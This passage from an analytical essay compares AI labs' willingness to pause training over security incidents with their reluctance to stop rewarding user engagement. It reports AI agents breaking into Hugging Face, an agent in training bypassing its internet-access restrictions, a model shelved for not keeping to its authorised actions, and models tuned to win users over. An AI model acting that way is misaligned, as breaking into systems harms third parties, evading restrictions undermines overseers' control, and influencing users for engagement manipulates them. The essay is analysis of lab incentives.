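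Such auditors could in principle examine influence on users, but the companies were responding mainly to fears about very powerful AI. Companies could also agree among themselves not to train on return rates, but each would be tempted to cheat, and the others might not notice without access to its training data. Competition authorities might also object to rivals agreeing to limit their products.

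### Why a pause for security is different

OpenAI accepted costly delays in 2026 when the danger was to security. It paused some of the RL training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August.

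In September an agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

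These decisions are evidence that competition doesn't always override caution. OpenAI stopped valuable work while its rivals were releasing new models. But it is much easier to stop work over a break-in than over a gain in engagement. A break-in happens on a particular date, the victim can complain, and the company itself may be the next target. Influence on users may appear inside the company only as good news. In April 2025, OpenAI released HH partly because users returned to it at a higher rate.

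A two-week pause takes about 4% of one year's training time, after which the company can resume work and sell the result. But a company that stops rewarding influence gives up the revenue every year for as long as its competitors keep earning it.

OpenAI withdrew HH within days, although users had liked it in tests, and later replaced GPT-4o with a less agreeable model. Both decisions show that it will sometimes accept lower ratings. But it withdrew HH after a public outcry, and when growth slowed after GPT-5, it made the next models warmer and returned to user signals. In the same month as the code red, executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2. We would learn more if a company tested two versions, found that the more popular one was ahead because it influenced users, and for that reason launched the other before anyone complained.
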